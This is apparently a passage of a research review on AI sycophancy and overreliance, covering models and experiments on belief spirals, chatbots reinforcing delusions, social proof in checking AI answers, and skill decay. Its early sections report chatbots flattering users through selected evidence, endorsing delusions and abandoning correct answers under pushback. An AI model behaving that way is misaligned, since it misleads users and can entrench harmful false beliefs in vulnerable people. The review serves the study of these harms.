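The claim that flattery deceives "even ideal Bayesians" applies very differently to the naive and informed users. The naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly but starts from a false assumption about the bot. She fits the definition of a misspecified Bayesian in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, an economics working paper: someone who applies Bayes' rule to a possibly wrong model of the signals she receives. The informed user has the right model, so her confidence has to match how often she is right. If every flattery rate is as common as she expects, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, so warning her removes most of the danger.

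Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when a billion people use these systems. A real warning is also much weaker than the one in the model, where the user knows exactly how the bot chooses its evidence and can calculate how much weight to give each reply. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was "trapped in a false universe", suspected his chatbot of flattery, but his beliefs continued to spiral. The model offers a plausible mechanism but can't show how often real people spiral, as The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out.

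### The loop in real conversations

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for such a loop in 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. A language model labelled about 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades from turn to turn. A version in which users and chatbots influence each other fitted the conversations far better than one in which chatbots echo their users but don't influence them.

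Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbots. The chatbots' influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and was the larger after about two turns. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbots' earlier messages on their own later ones. The bot in Chandra and colleagues' model lacks this influence because it responds only to the latest statement. If a user in the model voices a doubt about her delusion, the bot immediately supports the doubt, whereas a real chatbot may keep supporting the delusion. The model may therefore make recovery look too easy.

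The order of messages doesn't prove that one caused another, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. If a conversation turns to a subject that draws delusional statements from both sides, the chatbot's message may come first without having influenced the user's. The labels are also rough, since human raters disagreed with about a third of those that marked a user's message as delusional. Most participants came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, so their conversations aren't evidence of what happens to most users.

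### A puzzle with a hidden rule

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a theory similar to Chandra and colleagues' by assigning people to a chatbot that gave unhelpful clues in a puzzle. Using a puzzle avoided the ethical problem of assigning people to a chatbot that encourages delusions.

In their theory, the user states a hypothesis and the AI replies with an example typical of a world where that hypothesis is true. Suppose 100 people each think there is a 60% chance that the vaccine is dangerous. Sixty of them say it is dangerous and forty say it is safe. With the same probabilities as before, 36 of the sixty and 16 of the forty get an alarming report, which makes 52 people in all. They move up to 69%, while the other 48 move down to 50%. The average is:

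0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%

Batista and Griffiths prove that in their model, for any set of hypotheses, everyone changes their mind but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth. Someone who keeps stating the same hypothesis also becomes more and more sure of it, because every new example is generated as if that hypothesis were true.

The puzzle was a version of one that psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants learned that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and had to identify it. Many people guess something like "each number is two more than the last". The actual rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and received another sequence from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

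Batista and Griffiths assigned each of 557 people to one of five versions of the chatbot. One gave sequences that fitted both the rule and the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12. Another gave sequences that fitted the rule but broke the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third took random sequences of even numbers from a list, whatever the participant had said. The default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

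| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The fifth version had instructions to praise participants and make them feel clever, but none about which sequences to choose. In this group, 11.8% of users found the rule, which is no worse than with the default chatbot. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise.

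The difference between random sequences and the default chatbot is large, at 24 percentage points with a margin of error from 13 to 34. Dropout may explain some of it. About 16% of the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses, and people who were stuck may have been the most likely to leave. But even if all of that 16% had failed to find the rule, roughly a quarter of the random group would have found it.

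The evidence that agreement itself prevents discovery is weaker. People whose sequences fitted their guesses found the rule less often than people whose sequences contradicted them, but that gap could be due to chance. The random sequences may have worked best because they were more varied. A sequence like 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but is consistent with "even numbers in increasing order", while a random sequence such as 40-6-18 refutes both. An assistant that merely contradicts its users may therefore be less useful than one that shows them evidence unrelated to their guesses.

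The confidence results are clearer. People who got sequences that fitted their guesses became more confident, even though over 90% of them were wrong. The default chatbot had a statistically equivalent effect. Confidence fell sharply in the random group, which was mostly justified because about 70% of them were still wrong.

Every sequence in the table obeyed the rule, so the chatbot that fitted people's guesses resembles the truthful flatterer in Chandra and colleagues' model. The experiment supports the theory's claim that selected truths can make people more confident without making them more accurate. It is weaker evidence about spirals, because three rounds took a typical participant about five minutes and nobody had any stake in whether three numbers were even. People hold firmer views about vaccines, and those views may be harder to shift in either direction.

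It is also uncertain how often assistants flatter in ordinary use. Chandra and colleagues put the rate at roughly 50–70% for current models, based on tests with medical and mathematical questions. Batista and Griffiths report from the same tests that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, but changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. The tests measured how often models gave way when a user objected, while the model of belief assumes that the assistant flatters by selecting evidence, so neither figure can be used directly in it. The assumed rate matters a great deal, because the naive user's risk is 31% with flattery in half of all rounds and 3% with flattery in a tenth.

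### Colleagues who check, and colleagues who don't

A user who doubts a chatbot's claim can check it, which the users in these models never do. Ahana Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, models people who can, and who also see what their colleagues do. (This is not the Biswas whose team studied how people's trust changes over 30 trials.)

In the simulation, 400 people face 100 tasks each. They can solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. Solving alone takes effort, and success depends on ability. Accepting takes little effort, and its value depends on how good the person believes the AI is. Verifying takes time but catches some of the errors. People usually, but not always, choose the option that seems best to them.

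Users learn about the AI mainly by checking its answers. When they check, they find out whether an answer was right, partly right or wrong, and adjust their trust accordingly. They learn less from answers they accept unchecked, and tend to overestimate the quality of those answers. In one comparison, trust in a poor AI ended at 0.50 when people observed its errors by checking and at 0.53 when they didn't.

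Biswas scores overreliance as 1 when a person accepts a wrong answer without checking it, 0.5 when the unchecked answer is partly right, and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores over everyone. The average is about 0.30 when the tasks are hard and the AI is poor.

In the model, sharing experiences of the AI makes people's opinions more alike but doesn't change their average trust in it. If three colleagues rate the AI at 30, 50 and 70 out of 100, and each moves to the average after comparing notes, all three end up at 50, the same average as before. Biswas proves that this holds more generally as long as either each person has the same total influence, or the shared experiences come from the same kinds of task and nobody's influence depends on what they happened to see. Overreliance stayed at 0.30–0.31 whether the network was random or had a few very well-connected people, and whether or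 not people avoided counting the same source twice.

The result changes if people pass on opinions instead of experiences and the best-connected people hold unusual opinions. Well-connected sceptics lowered overreliance from 0.30 to 0.27. Well-connected enthusiasts raised everyone's trust slightly but hardly affected behaviour, because most people who might accept answers without checking them were already doing so.

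Seeing what colleagues do has a much larger effect. Biswas adds social proof, which makes accepting an answer unchecked more attractive when more of a person's contacts did so on the previous task. This makes skipping the check feel normal without giving the person any information about whether the AI was right. With social proof added, overreliance rose to about 0.51 in every type of network and the share of people verifying fell from 29% to less than 1%, even though the AI was no worse and the users were no less able.

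### A tipping point that disappears in the full simulation

To see why behaviour can shift so far, Biswas reduces the choice to two options, skipping the check or being careful. Let u be the share of people who skip it. In a steady state:

u = σ(θ(su − c))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Here s is the strength of social proof, and c is the advantage of being careful when nobody else skips the check. Decisiveness, θ, is how reliably people pick the option that seems better to them; in Huang and Vishnoi's equations, θ stood for skill.

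With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the equation becomes u = σ(6u − 3). If exactly half the people skip the check, social proof contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which cancels the advantage of care, and the share who skip stays at a half. This balance is unstable. If 40% skip the check at first, the share falls to 35%, 29% and 23% on the next three tasks and settles at about 7%. If 60% skip it at first, the share climbs to about 93%. Two offices with the same staff and the same AI could therefore end up with opposite habits because different shares of people skipped the check at first.

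This can happen only if θs exceeds 4 and c lies within a certain range. The curve on the right-hand side of the equation has a maximum slope of θs/4, and unless that slope is greater than 1, the curve meets the line for u only once. For these values of θ and s, the range for c is about 0.26 to 0.34. Wherever they start, about 2% skip the check in the long run if c is 0.4, and about 98% if c is 0.2.

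The full simulation showed no such lock-in, even though θs reached 6. Biswas started some populations with low trust in the AI and others with high trust, and they reached the same final state for every strength of social proof. This remained true when θ was 30.

The simplified equation gives everyone the same c, whereas people in the simulation differ in ability, trust and skill at checking. They therefore need different amounts of social proof to change their minds, so they change at different points instead of all together. The advantage of care also shifts with task difficulty and trust, so the population does not stay within the narrow range where two outcomes are possible. Chance variation among 400 people smooths out what remains of the jump.

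Checking still collapsed in the simulation, but it did so gradually as social proof grew stronger, and the population did not get locked into not checking. In this model, an office where nobody checks could recover once the social pressure eased. But the people working there might not notice the problem for a long time, because there is no sudden change.

Biswas tested three remedies in a population where unchecked use was visible, with s = 0.3. Regret is the value people lose by not choosing the best option.

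| Remedy | Share verifying | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Colleagues' checks are visible too | 100% | 0.07 |
| Social proof 40% weaker | 17% | 0.20 |
| Checking costs 75% less | 12% | 0.24 |

Biswas concludes that changing what people see works better than making checking easier. However, the comparison favours visible checking because Biswas set its strength at 1.0, more than three times the strength of the unchecked use it had to counteract. At lower strengths, visible checking produced only a partial recovery. Regret rose slightly when checking became easier, but this is probably not a sign of harm. Easier checking makes the best option more valuable, so people who still don't check miss out on more.

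The strength of social proof is an assumption, and the simulation reproduces known patterns of trust without being fitted to data. A company could test the central prediction by telling some teams how often their colleagues check AI answers and other teams how often their colleagues don't, then recording how much each team checks over the following months.

### When fewer people add to shared knowledge

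A person who checks an answer or works it out herself may also learn something that others can use. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model an economy in which such contributions decline. A doctor who puts effort into a difficult case learns about her patient and adds a little to what all doctors know, but only what she learns about the patient benefits her directly. Accurate AI advice about the patient gives her less reason to make the effort, so shared knowledge grows more slowly while new diseases and treatments make parts of it obsolete. In this model, advice about one patient is useless to a doctor without general medical knowledge. A more accurate AI therefore helps at first, but beyond some level of accuracy the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice.

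Shared knowledge can collapse to zero only if the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward exceeds 4, which means that a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by more than a third. Above that threshold, a sufficiently accurate AI makes shared knowledge collapse from any starting level, while a less accurate AI does so only if the starting level is low. When the elasticity is below 4, a more accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge but does not make it collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could prevent collapse by adding noise to the AI's advice. Better sharing of what people learn also helps preserve shared knowledge, and in the model it always makes people better off.

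Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends, and that it probably varies between professions, since licences, liability and professional pride also motivate doctors and engineers to make an effort. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model leaves out experienced people who maintain knowledge for its own sake. Their steady contribution would keep knowledge from falling to exactly zero, but it could still fall to a very low level. A more serious problem is the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, because AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures already add to it. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in an extension where AI supplies a fixed amount of new knowledge, and better personal advice still lowers the total. But if AI discovers more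 as its advice improves, shared knowledge could grow even while people make less effort. Kallel and El Louadi cite a fall of about a quarter in questions on the programming site Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT's release, which fits the model's prediction that people will contribute less in public. Programmers may also have moved the same discussions to private chats, so a fair test would have to track what they share elsewhere and whether anyone else can learn from it.

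## How well the models and experiments describe real cognition

Huang and Vishnoi model a learner who has one skill, loses it when she stops practising, learns nothing from tasks she hands to the AI, and hands them over only when the AI does them better. Psychological research on learning and forgetting, which dates back to the 1880s, supports some of these assumptions better than others.

### Skill as a single number

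*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports that after a year, trainees retained about 76% of their gain in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their gain in rated quality. These estimates have wide margins of error, but some mistakes clearly increased more than others. Trainees dropped the needle a median of 10 times, up from 2 straight after training, but made hardly any more unnecessary holes. *Surgery and technical skill decay* likewise finds no single time frame for skill loss, because different parts of a surgeon's skill fade at different rates.

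Huang and Vishnoi's model still has two long-run outcomes when they extend it to two skills. But the learner has a single delegation share for both skills, so she eventually keeps both or loses both. Real users can delegate one part of a task and do the rest themselves. The analyst with the high-street memo delegated only the wording, so her writing might get worse while her analysis stays good.

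The models also leave out most transfer, in which practice at one task helps with another. A student who delegates her algebra homework to an AI still uses algebra in physics, which should slow her forgetting. This protection is probably limited, because since Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth's experiments in 1901, researchers have mostly found that practice helps with closely related tasks but does little for distant ones.

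### Forgetting and relearning

The assumption that unused skills fade has strong support. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles and found that skill loss grew from almost nothing immediately after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis, found that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or about 1 over a year. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

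The larger analysis covers only skills with a physical component. Arthur and colleagues found that mental skills faded more than physical ones, so algebra skills may fade faster than these figures indicate. But they excluded studies in which people rehearsed the skill in their heads. Someone who reads an assistant's solutions may be rehearsing a little, which could slow the loss.

These figures allow a rough conversion of the model's arbitrary time units into months. With Δ = 2, a learner who delegates everything falls from a skill of 0.8 to 0.4 in about 1.5 units. If that takes 6.5 months, one unit is a little over four months. The learner who began by delegating 30% of her tasks would then lose nearly three quarters of her skill over about three and a half years. After eight or nine months, however, her skill would have risen slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43. A before-and-after test would show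 no harm, although a similar learner without AI would have reached 0.63.

Arthur and colleagues cite earlier reviews which found that the best protection against forgetting was overlearning, or continuing to practise after first getting something right. The model produces a similar pattern, since under full delegation a learner with skill 0.95 loses skill only about 30% as fast as one with skill 0.67. This difference comes from the factor θ(1−θ), which Huang and Vishnoi chose to keep skill between 0 and 1 and don't present as a fact about human learning.

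Much less is known about experienced professionals. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found few data on senior doctors, and 81% of the studies it reviewed tested retention to evaluate a teaching method. The Polish colonoscopy study followed experienced doctors, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to it. The colonoscopy study covered only nineteen doctors and didn't report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Neither the number of growths found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, although one might expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill. Advanced growths are rarer, though, so a study of this size could easily miss a decline in finding them.

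The models do worst on relearning. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and found that, a month later, he could relearn them in about a fifth less time than they had first taken. Huang and Vishnoi's equations, and those of Park and colleagues, track only a person's current skill, so a former expert whose skill has fallen to 0.1 improves as fast as a beginner who has never been above it. To represent relearning, a model would need a second quantity for how well the person once knew the material. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed a theory of this kind in 1992, separating how well people have learned something from how easily they can retrieve it now.

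The models therefore probably overestimate how hard it is for a deskilled professional to recover. They may be more accurate about the 13-year-old who never learned quadratic equations, because she has no earlier skill to relearn and next year's lessons will assume she knows them.

### Learning from work that the AI did

In the main version of the model, people learn nothing from tasks they delegate. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found a case where people learned more from delegating than from practising alone. They gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of professional writing. Some participants then rewrote a bad cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, some rewrote it alone, and some didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI.

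People who had practised with AI had made about a quarter as many keystrokes as people who had practised alone, but their new letters scored 0.38 standard deviations higher. The next day the advantage was 0.41, and the people who had practised alone were doing no better than those who hadn't practised at all. Nobody had told them what was wrong with their letters, whereas Huang and Vishnoi's learner gets feedback on every task.

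In a second experiment, with 2,997 people, the AI tool also beat personal feedback from professional editors, by 0.20 standard deviations. In a third, people learned as much from just reading a letter that the AI had improved as from using the tool. The raters scored letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, which favours the tool. When other people chose which of two applicants to interview, the tool had a small advantage over practising alone (54% against 50%) and none over the editors' feedback.

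One good example can show a novice what a clear letter looks like, but the fiftieth probably adds little. Such diminishing returns would reconcile this result with the fraction experiments, whose participants mostly knew the method already and needed practice. Huang and Vishnoi's extension, in which people learn from the AI's answers, keeps the strength of that learning, β, constant, but a more realistic β would start high and fall as people see more examples.

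The extension also complicates the claim that better AI is worse for skill. With Δ = 2, a learner with a skill of 0.4 who delegates everything needs a β of 8 to stay at that level if the AI's skill is 0.5, but only 1.6 if the AI's skill is 0.9, because she learns more from better answers. But a better AI gives her more reason to delegate, so the overall effect depends on whether she studies its answers.

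How long people think before asking may matter more than how often they ask. Wu and colleagues used a statistical model of their puzzle data to estimate each person's ability before and after the AI was available. People improved more if they had spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help. After accounting for this share and for initial ability, the researchers detected no relation between the number of requests and improvement. Participants chose how long to work alone, so the relation between time alone and improvement may not be causal. Each request also revealed the place of only one object out of six, which left some reasoning to do, whereas a complete answer from an assistant may leave none.

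### Saving effort

The learner in Huang and Vishnoi's model delegates more when the AI's results are better than her own. People also delegate because it is easier. Wu and colleagues charged some participants 0.10 points per request and others 0.18 for the same quality of help. The group charged less made about twice as many requests (6.7 against 3.3), though a difference of this size could be due to chance.

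Huang and Vishnoi note that their measure of loss could include effort, but in their equations a fully skilled person has no loss at all. Suppose instead that doing a task herself costs the learner some extra effort, e. Delegation then changes like this:

dp/dt = κp(1−p)[(1−θ)² + e − (1−θa)²]

For someone with full skill, the first term in the square brackets is zero, so she delegates more whenever e is greater than (1−θa)². That threshold falls from 0.25 when θa is 0.5 to 0.01 when θa is 0.9. At 0.9, a slight dislike of effort is enough to make a nearly perfect performer delegate more and more of her work, and high skill is no longer a stable outcome. The original equations leave out effort, so they may give too optimistic a picture of people using very good assistants.

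Some people enjoy the work or take pride in it, which makes e negative. The operators in Bainbridge's account who switched their plant to manual control at night would be hard to fit into a model where people care only about results and ease.

### Calculators, search engines and satellite navigation

Researchers have studied earlier tools for decades, although none of those tools did as much of the user's work as AI assistants do. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools. Students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally became better at pencil-and-paper arithmetic, but in fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, sustained use seemed to hold average students back. The effect depended partly on timing, since these children were still learning the arithmetic that the calculator did for them.

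The "Google effect" is weaker evidence of harm than its fame suggests. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remembered trivia less well if they believed a computer had saved it. They also reported that hard questions made people think of computers, but a large replication project failed to reproduce this second result in 2018. In later experiments by Joshua Schooler and Benjamin Storm, saving information weakened people's memory of it only if they had reason to think the saving was reliable. This looks like a sensible choice about what to memorise and doesn't imply that anyone's memory got worse. Žnidarič and colleagues, who searched specifically for harms, also cite work concluding that fears of widespread "digital dementia" are vastly overstated.

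Satellite navigation is a closer parallel because it takes over the whole job of finding the way. Lira and colleagues cite studies in which drivers who relied on it had poorer spatial memory. In one of these, from 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot retested drivers after three years and found that spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used it more. But they retested only 13 people, who had chosen for themselves how much to use it.

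A student with a calculator still has to understand a word problem well enough to know what to type, and a driver with satellite navigation still has to choose a destination. An AI assistant can read the problem, choose the method, do the arithmetic and write the explanation. The calculator studies are therefore reassuring about assistants that take over one step of a task, such as checking grammar, but are much weaker evidence about assistants that do the whole task.

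### The models' predictions and the Chinese data

In the model, people who start with less skill can delegate less before they begin to lose it. School data from China seem to support this when students are compared by school level. Strömberg and colleagues found that monthly exam scores fell by 24% among lower-secondary students and 17% among upper-secondary students. But the data seem to contradict the model when students are compared by achievement, since scores fell by 24% among the top third and only 16% among the bottom third.

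Neither comparison is a good test of the model. Older students are still beginners at each new topic, so they aren't more advanced learners in the model's sense. Teachers also said that high-school students had more supervised work and used AI less freely, so these students may have delegated less.

Strong students seem to have lost proportionally more than weak students largely because Strömberg and colleagues measured both groups' losses against the same average, not each group's own. If scores follow a bell curve, the top third would have started with an average of about 116 and the bottom third about 84. Losses of 24 and 16 points would then be 21% and 19% of the groups' respective starting averages.

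Other results fit the model less well. In the model, strong students should have the least reason to delegate, but among students who adopted AI, the top third started two to three months earlier than the bottom third. A desire to save time would explain this better than a desire for better marks. More skilled people are also more likely to resist outsourcing in the model, but students who kept up their homework hours had about the same earlier exam scores as those who outsourced their homework.

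The model can partly account for this if the AI was much better than the students. Strömberg and colleagues cite tests in which two Chinese chatbots answered about 90% of school practice questions correctly. If the other answers were complete failures, the AI's effective skill would be 0.68. With Δ = 2, anyone whose skill is below 0.68 and who delegates more than 19% of her tasks eventually loses her skill. Students who outsource most of their homework are far above this limit, so differences in their starting skill would hardly matter. The model still doesn't explain why about a fifth of the established users did not outsource, which may have more to do with parents checking their homework.

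The shrinking penalty is the hardest result for the model to explain. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, more people lose their skill as AI improves. Chatbots improved a great deal between early 2023 and June 2025, yet the loss in exam scores shrank, even among students who had all started in the same month. In the model, a learner who has passed the tipping point never starts to recover unless something outside it changes.

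Something outside the model may well have changed. For example, students or teachers may have adapted to AI, which the model doesn't include. The monthly exams also test new material each time, so they don't track one skill as the equations do. The data are therefore evidence against using the model to forecast what happens in schools, but they don't show whether delegation and lost practice reinforce each other in one person working on one skill.

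### Fitting the model to people

Huang and Vishnoi set out how researchers could test this directly. People do many similar tasks over several periods, and the researchers record which ones they delegate. The share delegated in each period gives p. Evaluators also score the AI's own work on the same kind of task, which gives its skill:

θa = 1 − √(average loss of the AI)

The researchers calculate the learner's skill by applying the same formula to tasks she does alone. She may keep the easy tasks for herself, so they need to include randomly chosen probe tasks that she has to do without AI. They then find the values of Δ and κ that best reproduce the changes in skill and delegation from one period to the next. From these values they can calculate the dividing curve and predict which way each person will go.

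In the worked example, a learner's delegation rises from 20% to 38% over four periods of 50 tasks, and her skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The AI's skill is 0.8. The calculation gives Δ ≈ 2.4, κ ≈ 4.6 and a critical level of delegation of 9.6% for someone as skilled as the AI. The critical level for this learner is no higher, and she delegates more than that, so the model predicts that she will keep losing skill.

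Huang and Vishnoi invented these data to illustrate the method, and their paper doesn't fit the model to real people. Wu and colleagues fitted a different model of ability to their participants, but it has no equation for how delegation responds to results.

Real data would be much noisier. Suppose the losses on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner does 40 tasks alone in a period. Each estimate of her skill would then typically be off by 0.02 to 0.03, while the changes between periods in the example are only 0.02 to 0.04. Researchers would need to use more probes or pool data from many people. The procedure also fixes the speed of learning in advance, because it treats one period as one unit of the model's time. The same person could appear to have a different Δ if the periods were weekly instead of monthly, so researchers would need to estimate the speed of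 learning too.

A fitted model gives three predictions. People above the dividing curve should delegate more and lose skill, while those below it should delegate less and gain skill. For people near the curve, a small early change, such as a few weeks of required practice, should have lasting effects. A better AI should lower the curve. Huang and Vishnoi accept that the theory would be in doubt if a person's side of the curve didn't predict later skill, if early reliance made no difference among people who started equally skilled, or if the curve didn't move as predicted when the AI changed.

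### How far the experiments reach

Most of the experiments do not settle these questions either. Liu and colleagues measured effects after people had used an assistant for 10 to 15 minutes. At the rates found in skill-decay research, nobody forgets a measurable amount in that time, so experiments this short can detect missed practice and reduced effort but not the slow loss that the models describe.

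Even a longer study needs a comparison group to show that AI use caused a change. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new items, tested right after they used AI, declined from week to week. Since no group went without AI for the four weeks, boredom or harder items could explain the decline.

Participants are often adults who do online studies for money. Wu and colleagues recruited only American residents with degrees, who may be unlike children learning to reason for the first time. Flat payments, trivial tasks and the sudden removal of the assistant probably all exaggerate how much people give up. People who know in advance that they will lose their assistant can prepare, and most users at work seldom lose theirs.

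The assistants have also changed since the experiments, many of which used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. As with the maths assistant in the Turkish school, a more accurate model could either reduce the harm or increase it.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Suppose an accountancy firm randomly assigns 1,200 new trainees to three groups of 400. For six months, one group works without an AI assistant, one uses it freely, and one must do most tasks alone for the first two months before using it freely. Groups of this size would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size that Liu and colleagues found in their larger experiment on fractions.

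Every month, all the trainees take a short test without AI. Half the questions cover skills they had on arrival, and half cover what they have learned since. The researchers pay a random half of each group for every correct answer. At the end, everyone practises without AI for two weeks and takes a final test. The likely explanations predict different results for the trainees who used AI freely:

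| Explanation | Monthly tests | With payment for correct answers | After two weeks of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never learned the new skills | Low on new material only | Still low | Slow improvement |
| They lost old skills | Low on old material too | Still low | Fast improvement |
| They stopped trying | Low on both | Mostly recovers | Little left to recover |
| They only prefer to use AI | Normal | Normal | Normal |

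The third group tests whether there is a tipping point, as Huang and Vishnoi argue. If people's habits settle at the same level wherever they start, these trainees should come to resemble the second group once the restriction ends. If there is a tipping point, some of them should keep delegating less and doing better than the second group.

Di Santi and Florida proposed regular tests without AI for the same purpose, and would treat a person's ability as preserved if the scores don't fall. That standard is too lenient for trainees, because a trainee who learns half as much as she would have without AI still improves every month. Only the first group's results would show how much less she learned.

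Taking the tests gives trainees practice, so some should take only the first and last. *Procedural skill retention and decay* notes that people relearn during a long test and so appear to have forgotten less than they had. The firm would also have to stop the first group from using AI on their phones, and six months may be too short for old skills to fade much.

Two registered trials cover parts of this design. Chen and Yu (2025), in *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities*, planned to give 600 people a set of mental tasks with or without a language model. Their registration describes a single session and no test after the AI is removed, so the trial can measure assisted performance but can't test any of the four explanations. Lippens and Van der Linden (2026), in *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, include a memory test after participants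 lose access. This may show whether people took in less while using AI, but not whether they could still do the work without it.
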